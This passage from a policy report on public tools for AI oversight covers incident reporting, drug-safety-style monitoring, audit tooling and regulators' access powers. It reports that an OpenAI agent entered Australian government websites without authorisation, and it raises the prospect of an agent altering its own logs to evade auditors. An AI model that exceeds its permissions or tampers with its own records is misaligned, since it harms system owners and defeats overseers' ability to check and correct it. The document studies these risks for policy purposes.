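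The government caused the last delay. OpenAI wrote to an address for security tips from the public, and almost 36 hours passed before a "daily sweep" found the email. Services Australia has a 24-hour cyber operations centre, but the centre evidently did not monitor that inbox. Staff confirmed the flaw on the fifth day, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it four days later.

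Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) then reviewed the case. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concludes that the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure were "inadequate". It also finds that the government's procedures worked for malicious attacks but were not designed to identify something this new, so nobody considered the wider implications early on. A technician correctly identified an ordinary server flaw, but no form or rule prompted the technician to ask how the sender had found it.

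On 28 September, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation. The government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider compulsory reporting with deadlines. It plans a regulator that could penalise companies that fail to notify it "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A drafter should replace "rapidly" with a number of hours.

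The new duty should also cover near misses. The prime minister called the direct effects minor, and a law that covered only serious harm would leave out the cases that give the most warning. One workable rule would require a report to both the regulator and the affected organisation within 72 hours whenever an agent gets into someone else's system without permission. A monthly count would be enough for attempts that the developer's safeguards blocked, because requiring a full report on each one would give the regulator its own false-alarm problem.

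### What the public money pays for

An early-warning system first needs an intake desk. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes about five employees, since a year has 8,760 hours and each employee works about 1,800. A desk with two people always on duty therefore needs ten employees, who would cost $2 million a year at the salary assumed above. Six technical specialists to verify reports would add $2.7 million if they cost as much as a testing body's staff. The total of $4.7 million is nearly half of CAISI's maximum funding for fiscal 2026. A small country could spend far less by adding two or three specialists to a cyber centre that is already staffed at night.

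California's reporting portal belongs to the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center and accepts confidential reports from developers and the public, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. If it is short of staff, a warning from a user or an outside researcher could easily go unread.

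Shared formats cost little and save analysts a lot of work. SB 53 requires four items in a report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It doesn't require the model's name and version, which an analyst needs to tell whether two reports concern the same fault. The office could add those fields itself. The European Commission has drafted a reporting template and wants its approach to match the OECD's common reporting framework, so that a company would not have to describe one incident in two incompatible ways. act legal points out that the draft lacks an expected field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

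A report may contain everything a criminal needs to repeat the attack, so the centre also needs encrypted channels and a current list of named contacts in each ministry, major developer and allied government. To keep the list up to date, the centre could send a fictional report through the normal route twice a year and time how long the right official takes to call back. These drills could reveal delays like the one after the Medicare email, which was more than a week too long.

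### Sentinel, the drug-safety monitor

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has run a national drug safety monitoring system for over a decade. In 2004, the arthritis drug Vioxx came off the market because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, after years of "murmurings" about side effects. *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes* describes how the public outcry led Congress to order a better system in 2007. The FDA launched that system, Sentinel, as a pilot in 2008 and began moving to the full version in September 2014, according to *Application of implementation science framework to develop and adopt regulatory science*.

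Sentinel leaves health records with the insurers that hold them. *Learning to Share Health Care Data* describes how the insurers convert their data into a common format, with the same tables for prescriptions, hospital visits, deaths and so on. When the FDA has a question about a drug, a coordinating centre sends the same program to every insurer. Each insurer runs it on its own computers and returns mostly summary results, which statisticians combine.

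Routine records, such as insurance claims, are especially useful for separating real signals from false alarms. After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. The pilot of Sentinel, the FDA's safety monitoring system, compared insurance records and found that new users of dabigatran did not bleed more often than new users of warfarin, the older drug. Incident reports alone could not have settled the question, because they don't include the patients who had no problem. The pilot did find a real risk with the vaccine RotaTeq, which it linked to about 1.5 extra cases of a bowel obstruction per 100,000 first doses in infants. The FDA changed its label in 2013.

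The FDA's contracts for Sentinel have cost tens of millions of dollars a year, although insurers had already collected the data for billing. An AI version could cost less at first, because it would need agreements with only a handful of developers. But those developers are the companies being monitored, and they may have a strong reason to hide their models' harmful effects, whereas insurers have little reason to hide a drug's side effects. A public body that sends queries to developers would therefore need a way to check the answers, such as planted records or inspections.

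AI logs also have no equivalent of the diagnosis codes that doctors give insurers, so nothing marks a conversation as the beginning of a fraud. Even Sentinel's data are thin, and *Broadening the reach of the FDA Sentinel system* proposes linking insurance claims to detailed medical records. Careful analysis can also take months. For one study of stroke and bleeding risks, it ran from December 2022 to August 2023. An AI monitoring system modeled on Sentinel would be good for verifying a suspicion but much too slow to raise an alarm overnight.

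Six years from launch to a full system would also be too long for AI. A separate American vaccine programme suggests a faster way to begin. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* attributes the programme's success partly to simple data, standard fields, and small transfers every week, month or quarter. Developers could start by reporting a weekly table of perhaps ten numbers, such as counts of confirmed attempts to misuse a model for cyberattacks and of cases where an agent exceeded its permissions.

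### Privacy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and a monitoring system could expose all of it. In the worked example, a system without a second stage would send 100,000 harmless sessions a day to human reviewers. Once the software exists, a government can also use it to monitor political speech, as the Chinese rules on content show.

Much of the most useful monitoring does not involve the public's conversations. In the Medicare case, the relevant logs recorded what OpenAI's own agent did during training and evaluation. Flaw registers and capability tests don't need user data either. A legislature worried about privacy can fund these kinds of monitoring first without losing much.

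Where user data is necessary, Sentinel's design protects privacy because the developer keeps the conversations and the public body receives counts. A second stage also protects privacy because analysts read far fewer harmless sessions. The law can require the developer to delete cleared alerts within a few weeks. It can also require the police to get a court order before they learn who a user is, except where someone's life is in immediate danger.

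A rule that only requires "deidentified" data would protect chatbot users much less than it protects patients. *Stroke and Bleeding Risks With Non–Vitamin K Oral Anticoagulants* used claims data without names and did not need the patients' consent, because the study counted as public health surveillance. Removing names from a table of prescriptions is fairly easy, but a long conversation about someone's divorce may identify the person without any name in it. The safer rule for conversations is that the text stays with the developer unless an analyst has confirmed a serious threat.

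## Building tools for compliance and outside audit

A log helps a regulator only if somebody can connect it to what the law requires. Compliance and audit tools do this by turning a legal duty into items that a person or program can check. They then gather evidence for each item from logs and tests, and record it in a form that outsiders can inspect.

### From a duty to a record

Suppose a frontier developer's safety framework promises to test each new model for help with biological weapons before release, and to add safeguards if the score passes a limit. An auditor can check that promise by breaking it into smaller ones:

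| Item | Evidence | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tested the same version that it released | Model identifiers in the test log and release record | Software |
| Testing ended before the release | Dates in the same two records | Software |
| The developer set the limit before it saw the score | Dated copy of the framework | Software |
| The developer added safeguards if the score passed the limit | The score, the settings in use, a test of the safeguards | Software, then a specialist |
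| The test was hard enough to reveal the danger | Tasks, token budget, transcripts | A specialist |

If the records use the same model identifiers, software can check the first three items in seconds. No compliance program can settle the last item, which matters most for safety.

The record also has to be hard to change, because a developer under investigation might want to edit a test log or backdate a limit. The law can require the developer to send the regulator a hash of each record on the day it creates the record. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing the file produces a different code. The regulator learns nothing about the contents until it asks for the file, and storing the codes costs almost nothing. A hash does not prove that the original record was true, so auditors still need to rerun some of the tests.

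### A small firm and Singapore's free tools

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the digital industry, gives such tools away through a subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. The older of its two main tools is the AI Verify Toolkit, now at version 2.0. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, the toolkit tracks 85 criteria in 11 checklists and tests models for fairness, explainability and robustness. A bank could use it to find out whether its lending model wrongly turns down more women than men. But the tests work only on models that process tables or images, so a company cannot use them to test a chatbot.

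Project Moonshot is for applications built on large language models. It has moved from beta to general release, and IMDA designed the released version to run automatically whenever a company updates its product. A companion program, Process Checks, handles the checklists.

A hypothetical 12-person company sells schools a chatbot for talking about feelings. A hypothetical law requires the company to take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from revealing pupils' personal data, and to be able to prove that it did. MangaChat offers a real chatbot of this kind to children and youths in Singapore, and the testing firm AIDX Tech has tested it. Singapore's own tools are voluntary.

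The company first needs to turn "reasonable steps" into something it can test. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) describes tests for five risks: false answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage, and prompts meant to bypass safeguards. The law in this example concerns data leakage. The company has to choose its own pass mark, because IMDA decided that no single standard could suit both a medical app and a customer helpdesk. The company decides that the app passes if it leaks data in fewer than 1% of attempts.

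There is no ready-made set of questions for data leakage, since the right questions depend on what data the chatbot can reach. The staff write 400 prompts that try to extract information such as a classmate's phone number. They also write a little code to connect Moonshot to the chatbot, then start the test with one command. The chatbot leaks data in response to 12 of the 400 prompts, or 3%.

IMDA recommends testing an application's parts separately when the whole application fails a test. The staff do this and find that the filter on the chatbot's answers misses phone numbers written with spaces. They fix the filter, write 400 new questions and get no leaks. By the 3/n rule for tests without a failure, the upper bound on the leak rate is now 0.75%, below the limit. A single leak would have raised the bound to about 1.2%, and the company would have needed to test more questions. The staff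 also check that the chatbot still answers ordinary questions, because a chatbot that refused to answer anything would pass every leak test.

Moonshot saves the results in a file, and the company then completes the checklists. In the AI Verify Foundation's *Complete Process Checklist*, a company answers each item "Yes", "No" or "Not Applicable", and may answer "Yes" only if it has documents to prove it. The company can then give an auditor a summary report and the test results behind it. But because the company ran everything on its own computers, it could leave out the failed first test unless the law required it to keep every run.

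A company that wants an outside opinion can join IMDA's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which introduces companies to testing firms. The two sides negotiate their own terms and have three months to finish the tests and write a case study. Under the rules in the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the test results stay confidential, the company can refuse to let regulators watch, and regulators do not certify anything. The EU's sandboxes, by contrast, give companies evidence of compliance.

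Uptake is still modest. By May 2026, the Sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total seems to combine 17 companies from a 2025 pilot with a new group of 13. Participants may use software other than Moonshot, so the total doesn't measure how many use Moonshot. About two years after the Moonshot project began, 296 people had starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *moonshot*, a page on the open-source project tracker SourcePulse. Companies seldom announce that they have downloaded free software, so Moonshot could have many more users.

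### Britain's assurance market

The British government has concentrated on the firms that sell assurance. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) puts the market at 524 companies and about 12,500 jobs. It estimates that the companies' gross value added (roughly, sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services) was £1.01 billion in 2024, and projects more than £18.8 billion for 2035.

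These figures come from the government's own economic analysis and depend heavily on definitions. Developers and users of AI also do assurance work on their own systems, and independent firms make up only a small part of the market. The roadmap also mentions an estimate of 161 assurance firms from an analysis published in November 2024. The number is unlikely to have more than tripled in the ten months before the roadmap, so the two counts probably cover different kinds of company.

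The projection of £18.8 billion by 2035 requires growth of about 30% a year for eleven years, and it assumes that Britain removes the barriers to widespread AI adoption. (Cavanaugh and Camilleri mistakenly give a similar figure for 2030.) Most of the £18.8 billion depends on how many businesses use AI, so a minister should not count it as the benefit of subsidising auditors.

The government's account of the market's problems is more useful than its forecast. Buyers cannot tell which services are good, and up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measurements that could cause harm. Assurance firms struggle to find people who know both machine learning and law. Clients often withhold information the firms need, sometimes for fear of revealing trade secrets.

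The roadmap's main remedy is a consortium to turn AI assurance into a profession, starting with a voluntary code of ethics and a list of required skills. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, BCS, the professional body for IT, leads on professional standards. AISI and the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, work on innovation and measurement. These measures will not quickly help companies that need an auditor this year.

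The government also created an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund to develop new ways of finding and reducing the risks of highly capable AI, and planned to open the first round in spring 2026. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry last updated on 28 July, lists the fund as active and describes support for research, pilots and prototypes, but names no awards. An earlier competition on auditing AI for bias gave four teams a total of just over £500,000 in 2024, and their tools are now public. The new fund is about twenty times as large, but less than a tenth of the extra money the chancellor promised AISI in October.

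### A free tool or a subsidised market

A free tool saves companies the price of software, but the expertise to use it often costs more. Martin Saerbeck of AIQURIS, a testing firm that took part in the Sandbox, told the AI Verify Foundation that running the tests was easy and that the hard part was knowing which ones to run and how to interpret them. The invented company with the school chatbot could install Moonshot in an afternoon, but its staff might not know that 400 questions were enough for a 1% limit and far too few for a 0.1% limit.

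A subsidised market can supply that expertise, but each vendor will prefer its own file format, which keeps customers from leaving and slows inspectors' work. The state can avoid this by owning the record format and a basic set of free tests, and letting vendors compete on everything else. Vendors can already build paid products on Moonshot under its licence.

Everyone should get the format, because it saves auditors more time as more companies use it. Cash should go to small companies. A large company can pay for its own audit, but a fixed cost of £20,000 might stop a small one from selling its product. Vouchers of £10,000 for 1,000 small companies would cost £10 million, nearly as much as Britain's whole Innovation Fund. The state should probably limit them to products that can do serious harm, because otherwise much of the money will go to companies testing low-risk products such as marketing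 assistants.

Britain also planned a free self-assessment tool, AI Management Essentials, mainly for start-ups and smaller companies. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the government intended to build it into public procurement later. If that happens, larger suppliers will presumably have to complete it too.

A country also has to decide whether to run one test platform or several. A single platform, like the one in China's Scholars' Draft, makes scores easy to compare. It also gives companies one set of tests to learn, and an error in it affects everybody. Several platforms are safer if they share definitions and a record format. Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for testing generative AI with benchmarks and simulated attacks. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* says the proposal builds on AI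 Verify and the Starter Kit. IMDA has also matched AI Verify's checks to NIST's risk framework and to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, so that companies can reuse their evidence abroad.

### What to certify

A certificate can apply to the software, the people who use it, their methods, their firm, the client or the product:

| What gets the certificate | What a buyer learns | What can still go wrong |
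|---|---|---|
| Testing tool | It finds known faults in sample cases | A careless auditor may use it badly |
| Individual auditor | The person has the right skills | The employer may allow too little time |
| Audit process | The method follows a standard | The standard may be out of date |
| Audit firm | It can do certain kinds of test | It may be lenient with a big client |
| Client's management system | The company has procedures for managing AI | The product may still be dangerous |
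| AI product | This version passed these tests | The next version may not |

Britain chose to start with individuals. The government considered certifying processes and accrediting firms, but decided that the market was too young and good standards too scarce. It also worried about delay, because certifying a cybersecurity product under the Common Criteria, an older international scheme, takes six months to a year on average, and an AI product could change its underlying model twice in that time. The roadmap did not cover product certification.

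UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, has nonetheless given the standards company BSI its first accreditation to certify clients against ISO/IEC 42001. Certification covers a client's management system rather than its products, so a certified company could still sell a bad chatbot.

Singapore accredits audit firms. It announced the first five, including AIDX Tech and PwC Singapore, on 14 October 2026 (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* charges no fees. Assessors check a firm's technical methods, finances and track record, and accreditation lasts 12 months. It covers only specific skills, so a firm approved to test chatbots for false answers may not be approved for anything else.

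Singapore's choice seems better for a law that will soon require audits, because developers will have to hire a firm and a list of approved firms helps them choose one. The British objection that standards are immature is fair, but narrow approvals that expire after a year limit the damage from a bad one. Tools are also worth certifying early, because testing them on reference cases with known answers is cheap.

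### What goes wrong

Companies learn how to pass a testing tool's checks. Many of Moonshot's test questions are public, so a company can adjust its filter until it catches those questions and little else. Companies can also skip the hard items on a checklist. AI Verify has 15 checks on reproducibility and only one on explainability, so a company could complete 84 of the 85 checks and still be unable to explain its model's decisions. A regulator should be suspicious if scores rise on the public questions but not on new ones, or if many companies mark the same difficult item "Not Applicable". Auditors can bring their own questions to each audit and require a written reason for every skipped item.

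Customers may also take a pass as proof of safety. An earlier version of Moonshot graded some tests from A to E, and the AI Verify Foundation's *aiverify-moonshot* shows that on one test of toxic language, any score from 0 to 19 out of 100 earned an A. A school that saw only the grade could not tell a chatbot that was almost never abusive from one that sometimes was. The foundation warns that even a test by an accredited firm is no guarantee and does not cover later changes to the product. If advertisements and contracts mention a test without its date or the version tested, people are probably relying on it too much. A good certificate would show the date, version, score and risks covered, and would expire when the company replaced the underlying model.

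An auditor that depends on its client's fees has a reason to be lenient. In Singapore's Sandbox, a company picks its tester after commercial discussions, which is harmless in a voluntary trial. In a compulsory audit, a strict firm could lose the client to a more lenient one. Typical signs of leniency are an auditor whose clients nearly always pass, and clients that change auditors after a bad report. The accrediting body can repeat one in 20 of each firm's tests, chosen at random, and withdraw accreditation from firms that keep missing faults. If the repeats cost as much as the originals, this adds 5% to the total cost of testing.

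A state that supplies the tool may have to answer for the tool's errors. If the school chatbot passes Moonshot's tests and then reveals a child's address, the company will say that it used the government's software. The agency may then hesitate to admit a bug, because that would cast doubt on every report that relied on the faulty test. Regulators should watch for companies that cite the tool as a legal defence, and for bugs that outsiders report but the agency does not fix. The law can treat a passing result as evidence of care, but not as a complete defence. It can also require the agency to publish errors and tell users which tests to repeat.

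Singapore's IMDA protects itself by leaving the tests to private firms and keeping its guidance voluntary. This works for Singapore, but a company facing a large fine will want more certainty than a voluntary guide gives. China's Model Law would instead let companies that pass a compliance evaluation avoid a penalty, so an error in the evaluation could let a guilty company escape punishment.

### How far the tools carry over to advanced models

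Almost all of the record-keeping carries over. Like the chatbot company, a frontier developer needs model identifiers, dates, approvals and links from each promise to its evidence. The Illinois audits will need this record-keeping by 2028, and the existing software could handle much of it after some changes to the list of items.

The tests carry over much less well. Singapore's Sandbox excludes foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build applications. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* argues that most testing has concentrated on these models and that attention should shift to the reliability of the finished product. Testing the finished product is reasonable for a hospital that wants a chatbot to quote its guidelines correctly, but neither the hospital's tests nor those for the Starter Kit's five risks will reveal whether the underlying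 model can take over a company's network.

Letting each company choose its own pass mark is a bad rule for tests of dangerous capabilities, because outsiders would suffer most of the harm from a lax mark. A public body should set the mark for these tests, or at least review it.

Singapore's newest guide, a starter kit for testing AI agents that IMDA released in October 2026, is the best candidate for reuse. According to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), testers identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, and then keep monitoring and retesting. They examine everything the agent did during the task, including the tools it used, the data it opened and whether it stayed within its permissions. An auditor could make the same checks on an agent inside a frontier laboratory. But an agent that is good at breaking into computers might alter its own logs, so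 the developer would have to store them where the agent cannot reach them.

Auditors of advanced models will need separate accreditation, because a firm good at testing customer-service chatbots may know nothing about pathogens. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set the requirements for checking AI in critical infrastructure, and that UKAS certify the firms that meet them. The same arrangement could work for audits of advanced models. It would take AISI beyond its present role as a research body, and the government would need to pay for extra staff so that AISI did not have to move people off model testing.

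## Giving the tools access, legal force and independence

A test does little for oversight if the developer can refuse to hand over the model or ignore a bad result. Moonshot, for example, was free to release Kimi K3 whatever AISI and CAISI found. A law that funds a tool should also specify who may use it on a company's model or records, and who must decide how to respond to the result.

### Matching powers to tools

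The table shows what each kind of tool needs. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer.

| Tool | Access it needs | Power that secures the access | Decision the result should trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The model before release, with filters off; engineers who can answer questions; weights for a few tests | Right to demand access, with a fine for refusal | Allow the release, require more safeguards, or delay it |
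| Monitoring | Logs of the developer's own agents; counts from user logs; staff who know the log format | Right to demand records and have the developer run standard queries | Open an investigation or restrict a feature |
| Early warning | Incident reports; the logs behind them; an engineer on call | Reporting duty with a deadline in hours, and a right to ask follow-up questions | Alert the people at risk, and suspend the agent or model if necessary |
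| Compliance and audit tools | Safety framework, test records and release records; interviews with staff; the model to repeat some tests | Right to inspect and interview, with legal protection for staff who speak | Order a correction, fine the developer or repeat the audit |

Testers can do most evaluations through a connection to the developer's computers. They need the model's weights mainly to study how it works internally or to retrain it, for instance to see how easily a criminal could remove its refusals. A leak of the weights can't be undone, so a law could allow access to them only when a connection isn't enough, and only on the developer's premises.

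Most support provisions do not cover anything in the last column. A legislature could pass a rule that automatically blocks a release if its test score is above a limit. Developers would know the limit in advance, but it would become outdated as quickly as the test. A more durable rule would give a regulator ten working days to allow, restrict or delay the release and publish its reasons.

The drafter then has to decide whether a release can go ahead if the regulator misses the deadline. If it can, the regulator can avoid a hard decision by doing nothing, but if it can't, a short-staffed regulator could hold up harmless models for months. I would allow the release unless the model had crossed a danger threshold published in advance.

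### AISI depends on goodwill

AISI has none of the powers in the table. Its pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. But it cannot compel a company to share a model, and giving it that power would require legislation.

According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a Commons committee found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-release testing, despite an agreement at Britain's AI summit in November 2023.

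In September 2026, AISI lost access to the models of two developers that had been cooperating. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations without giving it to AISI first. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported on 9 September that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A US official explained that "they're American companies" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

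The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind and American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. For Anthropic's models it lasted at least 32 days, counting from the report about Mythos 5.1.

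Even 17 days is a long time in model testing. The 17 days included 12 working days, and METR's list for the EU code gives evaluators at least 20 working days with each model. Restored access also came too late for pre-release testing of any model that had already gone on sale.

### The Commons committee's findings

On 18 November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the most detailed official criticism of this arrangement so far. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI's work but concludes that an institute relying on goodwill cannot be sure that it will see new models early, that it will hear about incidents, or that a developer will act when the two disagree about a model's safety.

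The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework. Four of them directly affect the usefulness of publicly funded tools:

- **Model access.** No statute entitles AISI or anyone else to test a model.
- **Independent verification.** Nobody outside the company has to check its safety claims.
- **Incident reporting.** Developers have no general duty to report when a model gets out of control.
- **Power to stop.** The government cannot restrict or halt the deployment of a dangerous model.

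AISI's lack of power to block a release matters most when it considers a model dangerous and the developer considers it safe. The developer can then release the model, and more money for testing would not change that.

A British power to stop would still have limits. The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese firms, outside Britain's jurisdiction, make most of the leading models, and that open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) are hard to control after release. The government could keep such a model out of public contracts and perhaps off British cloud services, but not off a criminal's own computer. The committee therefore also wants international cooperation and stronger safeguards before irreversible releases.

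The MPs stress that AISI is not a regulator, and that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with a government accountable to Parliament. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had already asked for a new oversight body "with teeth" that covers the whole AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026). The committee's report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), finds that many regulators deal with some AI harms but no single body coordinates them.

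I think the regulator should be separate from AISI. If AISI could block releases itself, developers would treat every conversation with its testers as possible evidence against them, and AISI would have a reason to defend its tests when a developer challenged them. The drawback is that the regulator would need its own technical staff to understand AISI's results, and would have to recruit them from the same small pool as AISI.

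### The government's response

The government usually has two months to reply to a committee report, so its formal reply is due in January 2027. Ministers have already indicated much of what it will contain.

On 30 November, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed four international guardrails: human control, openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and AI that serves the public good. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also offers AI companies AISI's help with independent evaluation, but they are free to decline it. Burnham told MPs that the independent experts could be "embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) by Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee that wrote *Guardrails for growth*.

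Six days later, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law that would require independent testing. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he did so because Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone. The government hopes to agree safeguards through its presidency of the G20 in 2027, but Burnham has kept open the option of acting before those talks end. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, had likewise told Byrne in September that the "full range of potential interventions" was under consideration.

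Ministers have long preferred to regulate AI where people use it. In October 2025, a peer asked whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered for the government that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. In April 2026, Narayan took the same position in another written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This approach works well enough for a hospital chatbot, but a health regulator has no authority over an agent that breaks out of a developer's test network before the product has any users.

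The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would fill only part of the gap in incident reporting. It covers essential services, data centres and managed IT providers, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A hospital would have to report an attack on its systems, but it is unclear from the Prime Minister's Office's description of the bill whether an AI developer would have to report an attack by its own agent, such as the one by OpenAI's agent in the Medicare case. In the United States, President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models, so Britain may have to rely on the US government to share those reports.

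### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose models that no British body has. The Commission uses them through its AI Office, in roughly this order:

1. The Office asks the developer for documents and information.
2. If these do not show whether the developer is complying, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk (a large-scale danger from the most capable models), it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must provide access through a programming interface or other technical means, which can include the source code.
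3. If the evaluation raises serious concerns, the Office can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A developer that withholds documents or access, or ignores a required measure, risks a fine of up to 3% of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million. The Act also sets up a panel of independent scientists who can formally alert the Office to a dangerous model. Under EU law, such an alert can lead to an evaluation of the model and then to a recall.

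Under the original Act's timetable, these powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Four months later, it is too early to judge how the Office will treat a large developer that resists.

With developers' agreement, AISI has often tested models weeks before release. The Office's powers depend mainly on a model being on the EU market, but they let it do more than AISI can when a developer won't cooperate.

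### The argument over compulsion

Supporters of voluntary access can argue that it is faster, because a tester can get an unusual version of a model within days, without a formal notice or an appeal. Engineers may also mention a worry that no form covers, and a company takes less risk by sharing an unfinished model if the result cannot lead to a penalty. The sponsors of the CAISI bill in Congress evidently accept this reasoning, since they kept its testing agreements voluntary and its information confidential.

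If access were compulsory, developers would still have to provide it after a change of management or a dispute over a bad result. But they might provide only what the law lists. If Parliament had passed a law in 2023 that required access to a model through a chat window, AISI might now have no right to the long agent runs it uses to test for cyberattacks.

On 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models, including open-weight ones, before commercial release. Metreweli compared this to safety assessments in aviation and medicine. Byrne has also pressed for stronger domestic oversight, while Reynolds takes the opposing view. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI reduce its dependence on early access by doing more research and supporting the British assurance industry.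 That would protect AISI's future, but the models would still need to be tested.

Reynolds's objection is reasonable if a model can't be sold in Britain until AISI approves it, because a developer could launch late there or not at all. It is much weaker against a duty to provide access that doesn't delay the launch. Developers already have such a duty in the EU, a larger market, and Britain could reduce the extra burden by accepting the same documents.

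A British statute might not have prevented the loss of access in September, however, because the obstacle was the developers' own government. Anthropic would have had to choose between a White House request and British law. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US government had gone further earlier in 2026 and blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. An agreement between the two governments to test new models at the same time is the best protection against an order like that.

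A statute would still help when a developer refuses for reasons of its own, as some seem to have done before the 2024 report. The law could keep voluntary agreements as the normal route and add a reserve power:

> Within 10 working days of a written request, a developer that offers an advanced AI model in this country shall give the Institute the access it reasonably needs to test the model for the risks listed in this Law. An agreement that provides at least as much access satisfies this duty.

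The phrase "reasonably needs" would cover new kinds of access without a new law. Developers could dispute its meaning in court, so the law should require them to provide access while the case continues. The duty would start only when the developer offered the model for sale, so AISI would still rely on agreements to see models earlier. The duty also wouldn't cover models that a company uses only internally. The law could cover these by applying the duty to every advanced model of any company that sells AI products in Britain, although this would be hard to enforce against a firm with no office there.

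### Independence from developers

A tester that needs access to a developer's next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. A House of Lords committee saw early the related danger of regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the companies they oversee. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the committee recommended better governance and transparency at the institute and its parent department to guard against this.

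The hardest conflict of interest to avoid is staff moving between developers and testing bodies, because people who have built advanced models are often the best at testing them. Former employees can also be valuable witnesses. In October, Byrne's committee questioned former OpenAI and Anthropic staff before putting their evidence to four developers, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The danger comes mostly from testers moving to developers, because a tester who hopes to be hired by a developer may soften a finding.

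Conflicts of interest involving an agency's leaders are more serious. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) is a letter to the AI minister from Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, about ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford. Clifford had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep the ARIA post. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by recusal, which means staying out of particular decisions. Recusal can work for a single grant, but it works less well for a chair, whose views on priorities can affect every project the agency funds.

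Developers can also influence what an evaluator publishes. Byrne told the Prime Minister that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A company may have good reasons to hide a security detail, but readers cannot tell whether it has also hidden an embarrassing result. The law can list the permitted grounds for redaction and require that the regulator receive the full text, much as the FRONTIER Act would for its audits.

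Placing experts inside the laboratories, as Burnham suggests, would give them much better access to staff and logs than a yearly visit would. But an inspector who works beside the same engineers for years may start to see problems the way the engineers do. American nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants and rotate them between sites, and an AI regulator could do the same.

Free credits for model use are a poor reason for AISI to depend on developers, because most tests are cheap to run. At AISI's average cost of $10 for a cyber task, 100,000 runs cost $1 million. Free computing and cash from developers may still be tempting, since AISI has £80 million a year by Metreweli's figure, while worldwide AI spending exceeds £2 trillion.

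The risk of accepting cash depends on what it pays for. Britain's Alignment Project takes money from companies, which seems fairly safe because its grants go to researchers who have no say over whether a model is released. Developers' contributions to a public biosecurity laboratory would be riskier if its findings could delay a donor's next model. The size of the gift would matter less than whether the laboratory could keep running without it. A government that accepts such money should collect it all upfront, so that the donor cannot stop paying after a bad result.

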